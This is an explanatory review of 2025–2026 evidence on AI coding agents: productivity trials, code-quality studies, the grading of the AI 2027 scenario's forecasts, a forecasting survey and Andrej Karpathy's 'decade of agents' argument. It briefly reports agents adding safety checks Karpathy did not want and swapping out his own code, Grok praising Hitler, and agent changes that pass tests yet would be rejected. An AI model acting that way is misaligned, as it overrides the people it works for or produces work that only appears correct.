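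METR's most recent experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, compared two AI models, so nobody had to work without AI. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to speed up the same program for giving a model additional training. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

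Participants could not hold back the tasks that suited AI best, because there was only one task. But the design compares two models, so it cannot show how either compares with working by hand. Making one program faster also suits an agent unusually well, because timing the program gives immediate feedback. As a pilot, the experiment mainly shows that METR has a workable replacement for its old design. It also shows that productivity estimates go out of date quickly, if a newer model can make so much difference to the same job.

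### More code, but not much more software

Faster programming is less useful to a company if the resulting code is harder to maintain. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this trade-off in 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. The study compared the change in each project after adoption with the change over the same months in similar projects that had not adopted Cursor. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect both groups, provided that the two groups would have changed in the same way without Cursor.

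In their first month with Cursor, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. That increase was gone after two months, but there were lasting increases of 30% in warnings from programs that scan code for likely faults and 41% in the complexity of the code. The researchers also found that the accumulated problems slowed later work. The early burst may have been worth less than it looks, but METR's trials could not detect the harm from lasting complexity because they stopped timing each task when it was finished.

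Three of the same researchers, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), repeated the analysis for more autonomous agents in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*. Most projects in the sample adopted these agents between April and July 2025. The researchers found that commits rose by 36% in projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool. Where programmers already used an AI code editor, the average rise was only 3%, which could easily be chance. Complexity rose in both groups, by 35% and 43% respectively. In the second group, it had started rising two months before the projects adopted agents, so the agents may not have caused all of the increase.

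METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of recent agents' code changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Someone has to find the faults the tests miss, and agents give that person more code to read.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured the effects of adopting coding agents at 718 companies, using records of code, projects and meetings up to March 2026. After a company adopted the agents, its programmers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The number of finished pieces of work rose by an amount too small to distinguish from zero, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes. Total employment at the companies did not change measurably.

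The finding of 30% more code but little more finished work is the strongest evidence in these studies on what companies produced. It covers many firms, includes agents specifically and does not rely on people's estimates of their own speed. One important limit is that only the last few months of data reflect the dependable models, which arrived in November 2025, and companies had hardly begun to change how they review code.

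Data on individual programmers are more encouraging but follow the same pattern. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, leading to 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Chen and Stratton's estimates may be lower because they count everyone at a company that adopts agents, including programmers who never use them. A 30% rise in releases is substantial, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match, so it is unclear how many people wanted the additional apps.

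Teams also seem to lose reliability as they gain speed. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* reports that DORA, a Google research program on how organizations deliver software, linked AI use to more frequent delivery and greater instability. This is a correlation, and teams under pressure to release quickly might both adopt AI and break things more often. Michels and colleagues cite a 441% rise in time spent on code review, in data from tools that track teams' work. They misread METR's second trial, which is a reason to be cautious about this figure, but Chen and Stratton also report longer reviews.

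An employer that bought coding agents in 2025 could therefore see far more code, hear from enthusiastic programmers and still ship about as much software as before. To ship more, the employer would also have needed to speed up review, either by hiring experienced reviewers or by using agents whose work needed less review.

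## The AI 2027 scenario and a survey of 421 forecasters

The plot of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025) depends on the kind of speedup that METR tried to measure in programmers. In this scenario, AI makes AI research go faster and faster until, in December 2027, AI is much better than the best human at every intellectual task. The story opens in mid-2025 with clumsy agents, so it begins with forecasts for the same year that Altman and Weil were talking about. In February 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues found that most of their descriptions of 2025 had held up, and that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they predicted.

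A survey that closed in January 2025 asked 421 people to forecast test scores, revenue and a few other numbers for the end of the year. Their forecasts were close on most of the scores and far too low on revenue.

### How the scenario works

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project to produce the scenario. He wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. Lifland ranks first on a forecasting leaderboard run by the research organization RAND, and Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario had anticipated $100 million training runs and American controls on chip exports, which gave the new one some credibility.

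The scenario follows an invented company, OpenBrain, which concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026 its agents make its algorithms improve 50% faster, so a week of research with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it. Kokotajlo and his colleagues call this a progress multiplier of 1.5. Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, and the rest comes from more computing power. If progress from computing power continues at its normal speed, a multiplier of 1.5 makes overall progress 1.25 times as fast, the average of 1.5 and 1. *AI 2027* gives a multiplier of 10 for June 2027 and about 50 for September. The most dramatic events therefore happen within a few months of 2027, and they depend on agents having become good at research before then.

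The title misled many readers. The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for these events, but they gave later years enough weight that they thought the events would probably not happen by then. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, meaning there was about a one-in-five chance that things would move at least that fast. Several newspapers later reported that the group had confidently predicted AGI for 2027, an error that AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) corrected. This matters for interpreting the grading, because people who publish a fast scenario should expect reality to lag behind it.

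### Personal assistants that few people used

In the AI 2027 scenario, companies in mid-2025 advertise computer-use agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito on DoorDash or add up a month's expenses in a spreadsheet. These agents ask users to confirm purchases, and they are more advanced than Operator but "struggle to get widespread usage". Other agents are beginning to transform coding and research. Coding agents take instructions through office chat programs and make large changes on their own, sometimes saving days of work. Research agents spend half an hour searching the internet to answer a question. The agents are impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice, and people share stories online of tasks that went absurdly wrong. The best agents cost hundreds of dollars a month.

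This describes 2025 better than any of the company leaders did. ChatGPT agent fell below a million weekly users within months, while programmers paid for Claude Code and Codex. The investor Toews had forecast the opposite about computer use.

Part of the description was already true when the scenario appeared. Operator and Deep Research were on sale, Operator was publicly known to be unreliable, and the coding agent Devin cost $500 a month. The new prediction was that computer-use agents would improve but people still would not use them much. That was not obvious in April, since OpenAI was planning for the opposite.

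AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) goes through the text almost sentence by sentence. On personal assistants, it cites the animation at the top of OpenAI's launch page for ChatGPT agent, which shows the agent booking a trip on Expedia, and notes that the product did not catch on. On coding agents, it cites Claude Code's $500 million in annualized revenue. The graders doubted that many people gave agents instructions through Slack or Teams, and thought coding agents had perhaps been slightly more reliable than they expected.

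The graders were too generous to themselves in two places. All their evidence that agents were beginning to transform professions came from programming. People kept using research agents in 2025, but there is little sign that these agents changed how analysts work. The graders also called a passage "fairly accurate" even though it said that AIs in 2025 "function more like employees". That statement was wrong by the demanding meaning of "agent", as the results from TheAgentCompany's simulated office showed.

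The scenario's predictions for late 2025 had more mixed results. In the scenario, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, but the graders put the real gap between the top American companies at two months or less. They listed the "MechaHitler" episode, in which xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, as a possible counterexample because they had predicted that no further incidents would be as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. Their account of how companies train a model to follow a written list of principles was already true when they published it, and they admitted it was "an easy one". The verdict that most qualitative predictions were on pace is fair but hard to turn into a success rate, since it mixes real forecasts with descriptions of what was already happening.

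### Progress at 65% of the predicted speed

The AI Futures Project estimated a pace of progress for the numerical predictions. A pace of 1 means that progress was as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast.

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
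| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Growth of coding time horizons | One of two curves | 1.04 or 0.66 of the predicted pace |
| Speedup of AI research from AI | Already noticeable | Behind |

Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April. The scenario predicted valuations of $500 billion two months later, but OpenAI took about six months to get there, roughly a third of the predicted pace. Its revenue slightly beat the prediction, so the scenario was wrong about how much investors would pay for revenue growth.

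The clearest disappointment was on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix real software bugs. The scenario forecast a rise from 72% to 85%, but agents reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. At the end of December the best score was 80.9%, still below the forecast.

This miss is less serious than it looks, for two reasons. First, the scenario's starting figure of 72% is very close to the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for its o3 model. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, rejected that score for their own survey because o3 had been given five attempts at each problem. If the scenario's figure came from the same result, agents started lower and gained more than 2.5 points. Second, a single model scoring 85% in mid-2025 would have had almost no room left to improve, since Epoch AI found that all the models it had ever run on SWE-bench Verified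 had together solved 87% of the problems.

Growth in computing power was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest single training run. The graders' best guess was that no company had done a run substantially bigger than the one behind GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. They described their uncertainty as extremely wide because companies publish so little about the size of their training runs.

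### Two curves for time horizons

To measure an agent's time horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and has the agent try the same ones. It then fits a curve for the agent's chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% time horizon (the value of t at which it succeeds half the time), and k describes how steeply its success rate p falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and k is 1, then p on a one-hour task is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/4), or 80%, so the agent's 80% time horizon is one hour. These horizons measure how long the tasks take a person, and the agent may need only minutes.

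Kokotajlo and his colleagues used 80% horizons to forecast when AI could do all of a company's coding. They estimate that real horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from their April 2025 model, in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario. But the graph they published contained an error, and horizons grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve it showed. The 1.04 figure is the better test of their model, but 0.66 is the better test of what they published, because readers in April 2025 could see only the faulty curve.

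The gap between the curves points to a deeper problem with using time horizons to predict dates. Suppose an agent's horizon is one hour and doubles every four months. It will reach 160 hours, about a working month, after 29 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, it will get there in less than 22 months, and the horizon will become infinite after 40. The first few data points on the two paths look almost the same, so the paths are hard to tell apart from a year of measurements.

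It is also unclear what horizon an agent would need to replace programmers. The old model's curve, run at the scenario's speed, reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026. A newer model that the AI Futures Project adjusted to the same speed reaches about a working year (2,000 hours) by then, roughly 17 times as long. If METR measured a horizon of two months this December, AI would be ahead of the old model's curve but behind the newer one's.

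By August 2026 the group had come to see time horizons as a usable tool with "huge weaknesses". In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubted whether any finite horizon would mark the point at which an AI company would rather lose its programmers than its AI. They began to rely more on revenue and on estimates of how much AI speeds up coding. Horizons are also becoming harder to measure, because someone has to pay skilled people to complete the long tasks first. Horizons also describe coding much better than other work, such as the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

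### How much AI sped up research

Progress fell furthest behind the scenario in how much AI speeds up research, which the scenario's later events depend on. The graders estimated that the speedup at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally estimated for the start of the scenario.

AI's contribution may still have grown. METR's first trial, published after April 2025, found that AI slowed down experienced programmers, which led the AI 2027 team to cut its estimate for early 2025. Suppose the team had first put the multiplier at 1.1 in April and predicted 1.3 for December, then revised the April figure to 1.0 and estimated 1.1 for December. The December level would show no progress towards the prediction, because it equals the original April estimate, but the increase of 0.1 would be half the predicted 0.2. Both readings are legitimate, so an average that includes this measure will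 depend on which one the graders use.

Any such estimate rested on little evidence. The AI Futures Project had METR's trial, which covered early 2025, and a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff reported a median twofold speedup in coding. METR's trial had shown that such self-reports can be very inaccurate. Coding is also only part of research, and a programmer who writes an experiment twice as fast still has to wait for computers to run it. The graders therefore thought that a doubling in coding speed implied much less than a doubling in research speed. In the scenario, the research speed multiplier reaches 1.9 by the end of 2026.

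### From 2027 to 2029

In the scenario, coding automation turns into superintelligence between January 2027 and January 2028, or 21 to 33 months after April 2025. If progress runs at 65% of the scenario's speed, those intervals stretch to about 32 and 51 months, which moves the start to late 2027 and the end to mid-2029. These dates change considerably with the assumed pace.

| Assumed pace | Scenario's January 2027 becomes | Scenario's end of 2027 becomes |
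|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

These four rates come from the same grading. The main averaging methods the graders displayed gave rates between 58% and 66%. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%.

The calculation assumes a constant pace, but in the scenario progress accelerates as AI does more of the research. AI did little of it in 2025, so that year's pace mostly reflects how quickly people and computers were improving AI, and doesn't measure how much AI's help will speed up further progress. The graders adjusted for one part of this problem, an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and research staff, which pushed their dates back by another six months to a year.

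### Grading one's own forecasts

Kokotajlo and his colleagues graded their own predictions, as Marcus did, and had an obvious interest in the result. People pay attention to the later part of the scenario partly because the earlier part seems to be coming true. But they published a spreadsheet of every numerical prediction and its outcome so that others could check the grading, pointed out the error in their graph, and chose a headline figure near the low end of the available range.

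That choice matters because 65% and 84% are quite different results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions graded concerned computing power, so averaging all 15 would give that subject almost half the weight. The graders instead averaged within each subject and then across subjects, so the seven computing predictions together counted no more than a subject with only one or two. They argued that the greatest uncertainty about AI's future is how capable a given amount of computing power will make it, and that direct measures of capability are therefore more informative.

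This is the better method for a scenario about what AI can do, because the seven predictions about computing power raise the simple average. If those seven ran exactly on pace, a rough calculation shows that the other eight must have averaged only about 53% for all 15 to average 75%. But eight predictions are few, and one of them concerns a test on which scores were already near the maximum, while another depends on guesses about research speed. The 65% is therefore a rough figure, best read as progress somewhat slower than in the scenario.

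It also averages things that matter to different people. An investor who used the scenario to forecast OpenAI's 2025 sales would have guessed slightly too low. A software company that used it to predict test scores would have expected agents to be much better by the summer than they were.

The group graded itself again in August 2026 and put the pace at about 70% to 90%. Some of the rise came because Lifland and colleagues dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the big miss on SWE-bench Verified. They also found new failures. The scenario has the Chinese government merging the country's AI research into one national effort in mid-2026, and they saw no sign of this. Their worst numerical miss was the prediction of how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

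Then in November the most important number changed direction. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic to calculate a 1.7-times speedup from AI, five months ahead of the scenario. The result surprised them, and they moved their dates for advanced AI much earlier. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by that month.

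If METR's tentative estimate is roughly right, the quantity that was furthest behind the scenario's timetable in February was ahead of it by the autumn. Someone who had stretched the timetable to match the pace measured in 2025 would not have predicted this.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

The AI Digest, which publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI, ran its survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Two of the three organizers, Dean and Lifland, also worked on *AI 2027*, so the survey's questions reflect the same concerns. For five questions, forecasters predicted the best score on a test by the end of 2025. The others covered revenue, public opinion and how dangerous OpenAI would judge its own models to be.

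AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and Twitter account, and some well-known AI forecasters shared the survey with their followers. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, though four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. The respondents expected a lot from AI soon, so their forecasts are weak evidence of what the public or most businesses thought.

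Respondents could also give a range they were 80% sure would contain the result. The last column shows how many of those ranges contained it.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
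| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The forecasts of test scores were good. All five scores rose substantially in a year, and on four of the five the median forecast was within 13 points of the actual score, or within 0.13 on RE-Bench's scale, where 0 is the starting code and 1 is an expert's solution. The group's forecasts were too high on one test, too low on two, and almost exactly right on the other two, so they showed no general tendency to exaggerate.

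Some of that accuracy was luck. On 20 December, partway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, which scored about 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best had been 2%. Binksmith and colleagues reported that this score already beat the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement. The overall median of 40% matched the result because it combined these early forecasts, which were much too low, with later ones that were somewhat too high.

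The scores are also less certain than the table suggests. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems, and OSWorld changed during the year. The survey gave 35% as the best Cybench score so far, but its organizers didn't know that an American government institute had already measured 45% for an OpenAI model. Given the higher figure, people might have forecast a higher score, though probably not one as high as 82%.

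Epoch AI read the respondents' explanations and found another reason for the error on Cybench. Many thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would invite scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, some expected rapid progress because companies compete to announce high scores. That reasoning was sound, but the group still forecast too high a score. *AI 2027* also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified a few months later, but this is hardly independent evidence, because the same people worked on both.

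The forecasters did less well on OpenAI's ratings of its models' risks. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65% for the rating of how well models could act on their own, and 30% for help with biological and other weapons. Epoch AI counted all three as having happened. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The weapons question contributes most of the total error, but its outcome is debatable because OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues said in May that they would not be able to settle the question. Without it, the average is 0.14.

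Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the test scores slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but the difference was small enough to be chance. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Larsen came 16th of 413 and Kokotajlo 41st, and that both overestimated the RE-Bench score. People who agree about next year's scores can still disagree by decades about when AI will transform the economy, because they disagree about how much the scores mean.

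### Why the revenue forecast was so low

The respondents' largest error was about revenue. The three companies' combined annualized revenue reached $30.4 billion, nearly twice the median forecast and outside 42% of the forecast ranges. Even respondents who did very well underestimated it. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue.

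Nearly half of the error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey's $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the companies' true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the survey's starting figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, since revenue actually multiplied by about 4.8. *AI 2027* also underestimated growth, with AI companies' revenues tripling over 2025, although its figure for the leading company was close.

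Respondents had also read in the survey that OpenAI expected $11.6 billion in revenue in 2025. A company growing that fast would be earning well above its yearly average by December, and Anthropic's sales would add to the total. A forecast of $16 billion for all three companies therefore implied that OpenAI would barely meet its target. Respondents may have discounted the projection, as is usually sensible when a company is raising money, but it proved correct.

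In a remark that Epoch AI quoted in its analysis, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that models become more impressive at the rate that people with short timelines predict, "but more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". The test scores support the first part of his claim, but revenue from customers grew faster than even a group of AI enthusiasts expected, which seems to contradict the second.

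But much of that money had little to do with agents. OpenAI came to expect only $1.4 billion from agents in 2025, while its total annualized revenue was heading for $20 billion. Claude Code was important to Anthropic, but Anthropic was a smaller business than OpenAI. Most customers in 2025 were paying for a chatbot or for access to models to use in their own products. The companies correctly predicted that AI would sell extremely well that year, which the survey's respondents had doubted, but very little of the revenue came from digital coworkers.

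## Andrej Karpathy's argument that agents would take a decade

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022, gave the best-known explanation of why digital coworkers had not arrived in 2025. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast on 17 October 2025 that people should speak of "the decade of agents", because "the year of agents" reflected "over-prediction" in the industry.

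Two months later, Karpathy was leaving most of his own programming to agents. He publicly changed his mind about coding agents, but he did not revise his ten-year estimate in his 2026 statements, and part of his argument still holds.

### What agents lacked

The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked what would take so long. Karpathy compared agents to an employee or intern and asked Patel when he would prefer to have Claude or Codex do the work of someone on his staff. Karpathy said Patel did not use them this way because agents "just don't work". He said they were not intelligent enough or multimodal enough (able to handle images and sound as well as text), could not operate a computer, and lacked continual learning, the ability to remember what they were told and improve on the job.

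Continual learning would let a model retain what it learns from use. A language model stores what it learned in training in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Karpathy called this stored knowledge a "hazy recollection" of everything the model had read. The text of the current conversation works more like short-term memory, and the model can use it precisely, but the next conversation starts without that text and with the same weights. People seem to turn some of the day's experience into lasting knowledge while they sleep, and Karpathy said language models had no equivalent. He imagined a model reviewing what had happened, creating practice material from it, and training a small set of extra weights for each user.

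If a manager tells a new human assistant that one client never takes calls before ten, the assistant will still remember months later, but an AI agent will have this information only if the software around the model saved a note and supplies it at the right moment.

Karpathy's main evidence about the agents' intelligence came from writing nanochat, a program he had just released that builds a small version of ChatGPT from start to finish in about 8,000 lines. It trains the model on eight chips, which have to combine their results during training. Programmers normally use a standard tool for this, but Karpathy had written his own routine, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard tool. They also added safety checks he did not want and used outdated functions. He concluded that they were "not net useful" on the project and wrote most of it himself, with autocomplete.

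Agents did help Karpathy write a report and translate part of the program into Rust, a language he knew less well. He had tests and a working version to check the translation against. METR's first trial had also found that AI helped developers more on unfamiliar tasks. Patel pointed out that if agents were worst at writing original code, they would contribute least to AI research, which *AI 2027* expected them to accelerate. Karpathy agreed that this was why his timelines were longer.

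### Why ten years

The ten-year figure was the least supported part of Karpathy's argument. When Patel asked why he had not said one year or fifty, Karpathy cited about 15 years of watching people's predictions about AI succeed or fail. He said the problems seemed solvable but difficult, and "it just feels like a decade to me".

Some of that experience came from OpenAI, where he had worked on an early agent that used a mouse and keyboard on web pages. It learned by trial and error, but random clicking so rarely led to a reward that it had almost nothing to learn from. He thought the project was years too early because researchers first had to build language models. He also thought the field had tried to build complete agents too soon several times, and that some parts might still be missing.

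He also expected progress to stay gradual. He had once rebuilt a 1989 neural network that reads handwritten digits, using algorithms from the following 33 years. This halved its errors, but further gains required more data and computing power. He concluded that algorithms, data and computing power all have to improve together. Yet he also said that AI had gone through two or three "seismic shifts" during his career and that he expected more. The timing of such shifts is hard to predict from the average pace of past progress.

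Self-driving cars gave him a more detailed argument, which he called a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, one that works 99% of the time has two, and so on. Karpathy said that each nine takes the same amount of work:

Reliability = 1 − 10^(−n)

Work = c × n

Here n is the number of nines and c is the work needed for each. Going from 90% to 99.9% takes twice as much work as reaching 90% did. Karpathy thought his team at Tesla had gained two or three nines in five years. At that pace, a decade would bring four to six. He did not make this calculation, but it shows how his years at Tesla could lead him to estimate a decade for agents.

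Later nines matter because errors compound, as Marcus had warned. On a job of 100 steps, adding a third nine to the reliability of each step, from 99% to 99.9%, raises the chance of a faultless result from about 37% to about 90%. A system with one nine can still perform very well in a demonstration. Karpathy had a faultless ride in an early Waymo car around 2014, but in 2025 he still considered self-driving far from finished. The cars were few and expensive, and he believed remote staff were helping them more than passengers realized.

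Patel objected that much of the work on self-driving had gone into perception and common sense, and that language models already provide both, so putting an agent into a new profession might be like taking a finished car to a new city. He added that copying software costs far less than building cars. Karpathy accepted the point about cost but thought models still had too many gaps to be compared to a finished car. He also argued that software mistakes can be as serious as crashes, since one security flaw could expose millions of people's Social Security numbers.

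The analogy works best for agents that nobody supervises. A driverless car has to avoid crashes on its own, but a programmer can test an agent's change and reject it before it does any harm. That is why Anthropic could sell Claude Code while it still made frequent mistakes. The march of nines is a good reason to expect a long wait for unsupervised agents, but it is a poor guide to when agents become useful.

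Karpathy expected companies to hand over work gradually, along what he called an "autonomy slider". In call centers, he thought AI would take 80% of the volume, while people handled the rest and each supervised about five AIs. He would wait a year or two before judging the result, in case companies had to rehire. Salesforce had already reported that agents resolved 84% of conversations on its help website, so his forecast for this kind of work was not pessimistic.

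### How the claim hardened

Karpathy worried during the interview that he sounded too gloomy. "I'm actually optimistic," he said, explaining that he was reacting to people who exaggerated to raise money or attract attention. He called the early agents "extremely impressive" and used Claude and Codex every day. He also doubted that companies were overbuilding data centers. In a later post, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, he described his timelines as "5-10X pessimistic" compared with those at a San Francisco AI party, but still more optimistic than those of AI sceptics. If his own estimate was ten years, that would mean the partygoers expected AGI in one or two.

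Later accounts left out much of this moderation. Coacci (2025), addressing workers worried about their jobs, described the claim as a decade "before they even work", though the article did mention that Karpathy used agents. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought AGI was "at least a decade away", which turned his rough central estimate into a minimum. The podcast's title, *AGI is still a decade away*, had already confused the question of when agents will work with the question of when AGI will arrive. Karpathy defines AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, and an agent could work as well as a decent intern long before it met that standard.

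Newport drew on the interview when he concluded of 2025 that "we actually don't know how to build the digital employees" that the industry had promised. Marcus told him that companies were "building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools" and that language models could never deliver on the promises. Newport wrote that Karpathy "implicitly agreed". Karpathy did agree that the industry had over-predicted, but unlike Marcus, he considered the problems solvable, and he guessed that AI in ten years would still be a giant neural network trained in much the same way. An investor who believed Marcus would therefore look for a different technology instead of continuing to fund this one and waiting, as Karpathy's view would suggest.

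### Replies to the decade

Willison (2025) replied the next day that coding agents "are here already" by his more modest definition. Karpathy's daily use of Claude and Codex supports this, so the two disagreed mostly about what "agent" means.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought calling 2025 the year of agents was "at least premature", though coding gave the claim some support. But he disagreed that agents would take a decade, which he wrote "seems like an eternity". He suggested that 2026 might be the year of agents, with much larger effects in 2027 and 2028. He thought agents outside coding suffered less from a lack of intelligence than from missing context and trouble with particular tasks such as computer use. He believed developers could fix these problems fairly quickly if they put in the work. He also doubted that continual learning was a separate obstacle, since a harness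 can put a great deal of information into the conversation and developers had made little effort to improve agents' memory.

Mowshowitz's strongest objection was that Karpathy had based his expected pace of progress for the next ten years on the previous ten. Investment had grown enormously, and Mowshowitz thought AI was already speeding up AI research, so he saw no reason to expect 2025–2035 to resemble 2015–2025. Later evidence favours him. METR tentatively estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as before, mostly because of AI.

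Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, found it strange that "AGI is one decade away" had become the position of people opposed to hype, because ten years might not be enough time to prepare for it.

### What Karpathy said in 2026

In November 2025 Karpathy was writing about 80% of his code by hand and leaving 20% to agents. In December the proportions reversed, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, which reported his January 2026 post. He called it the biggest change to how he works in about two decades of programming, and said Claude and Codex had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence".

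The same post listed many faults, including that agents made wrong assumptions and built on them, failed to ask for clarification, and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. Karpathy advised programmers to "watch them like a hawk" on code that mattered. He said the main benefit to him was being able to take on more projects, rather than working faster.

On 26 February Karpathy wrote that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He added that there were "a number of asterisks". In the same post, The Decoder reported, he wrote that agents still needed "high-level direction, judgement, taste, oversight".

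This statement exaggerates the change. In October he had called the older agents impressive, and in April 2026 he remembered them as helpful but in need of correction. The Decoder's headline also exaggerated by saying that he had called agents "useless" in October. He had said that they "just don't work" in place of an employee, although he used them every day. But he did change his mind, and others noticed the same improvement. Willison dated it to November, when the new models came out, and Karpathy to December, when he was on a break and had time to try them.

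By March, agents were working on nanochat itself. Willison described Karpathy's new system, autoresearch, in which a coding agent runs hundreds of experiments with little supervision to find better ways of training nanochat. Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the online shopping company Shopify, applied a variant of it to Liquid, the company's 20-year-old software for building web pages. After about 120 automated experiments, Liquid was 53% faster on benchmarks. Its 974 existing tests helped catch changes that broke something.

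This weakens Karpathy's October argument that agents could contribute little to AI research. It does not show that agents could have written nanochat, because an agent improving a finished program gets a score after every experiment and does not have to decide how to organize the program.

Karpathy described the December change again on 20 April at an event held by the venture capital firm Sequoia. He recalled that the agents' work kept coming out right, and eventually he "couldn't remember the last time I corrected it". At the same event, Sequoia partner Sonya Huang declared 2026 the year of agents, according to Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026).

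Karpathy gives his own example of a remaining weakness in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), which he had an AI model write from the talk and his earlier posts. An agent building the payment system for one of his apps matched purchases to accounts by email address, so a customer who paid with one address and logged in with another could lose the purchase. The code looked plausible, and a person had to notice that each user needed a permanent identifier.

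Karpathy's later statements need more caution because he joined Anthropic in May (Axios, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, 2026). He was hired to build a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model (Quartz, 2026). In October he had thought agents were bad at this kind of work. Taking the job is good evidence that he had changed his mind, but it also gave him a stake in Claude's success.

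In June he wrote of Claude Fable 5 that "working software increasingly comes out on a tap". Later that month Anthropic introduced Claude Tag, which lets a company's staff give Claude tasks in Slack as they would a colleague. Karpathy (2026) described it as a "self-contained, persistent, asynchronous entity" working alongside teams of people, and wrote that "it works and it is awesome". His description comes close to the employee he had in mind in October, but he was now praising his employer's product. Epoch AI tested six models on its own work in November, and none met its standard for an employee.

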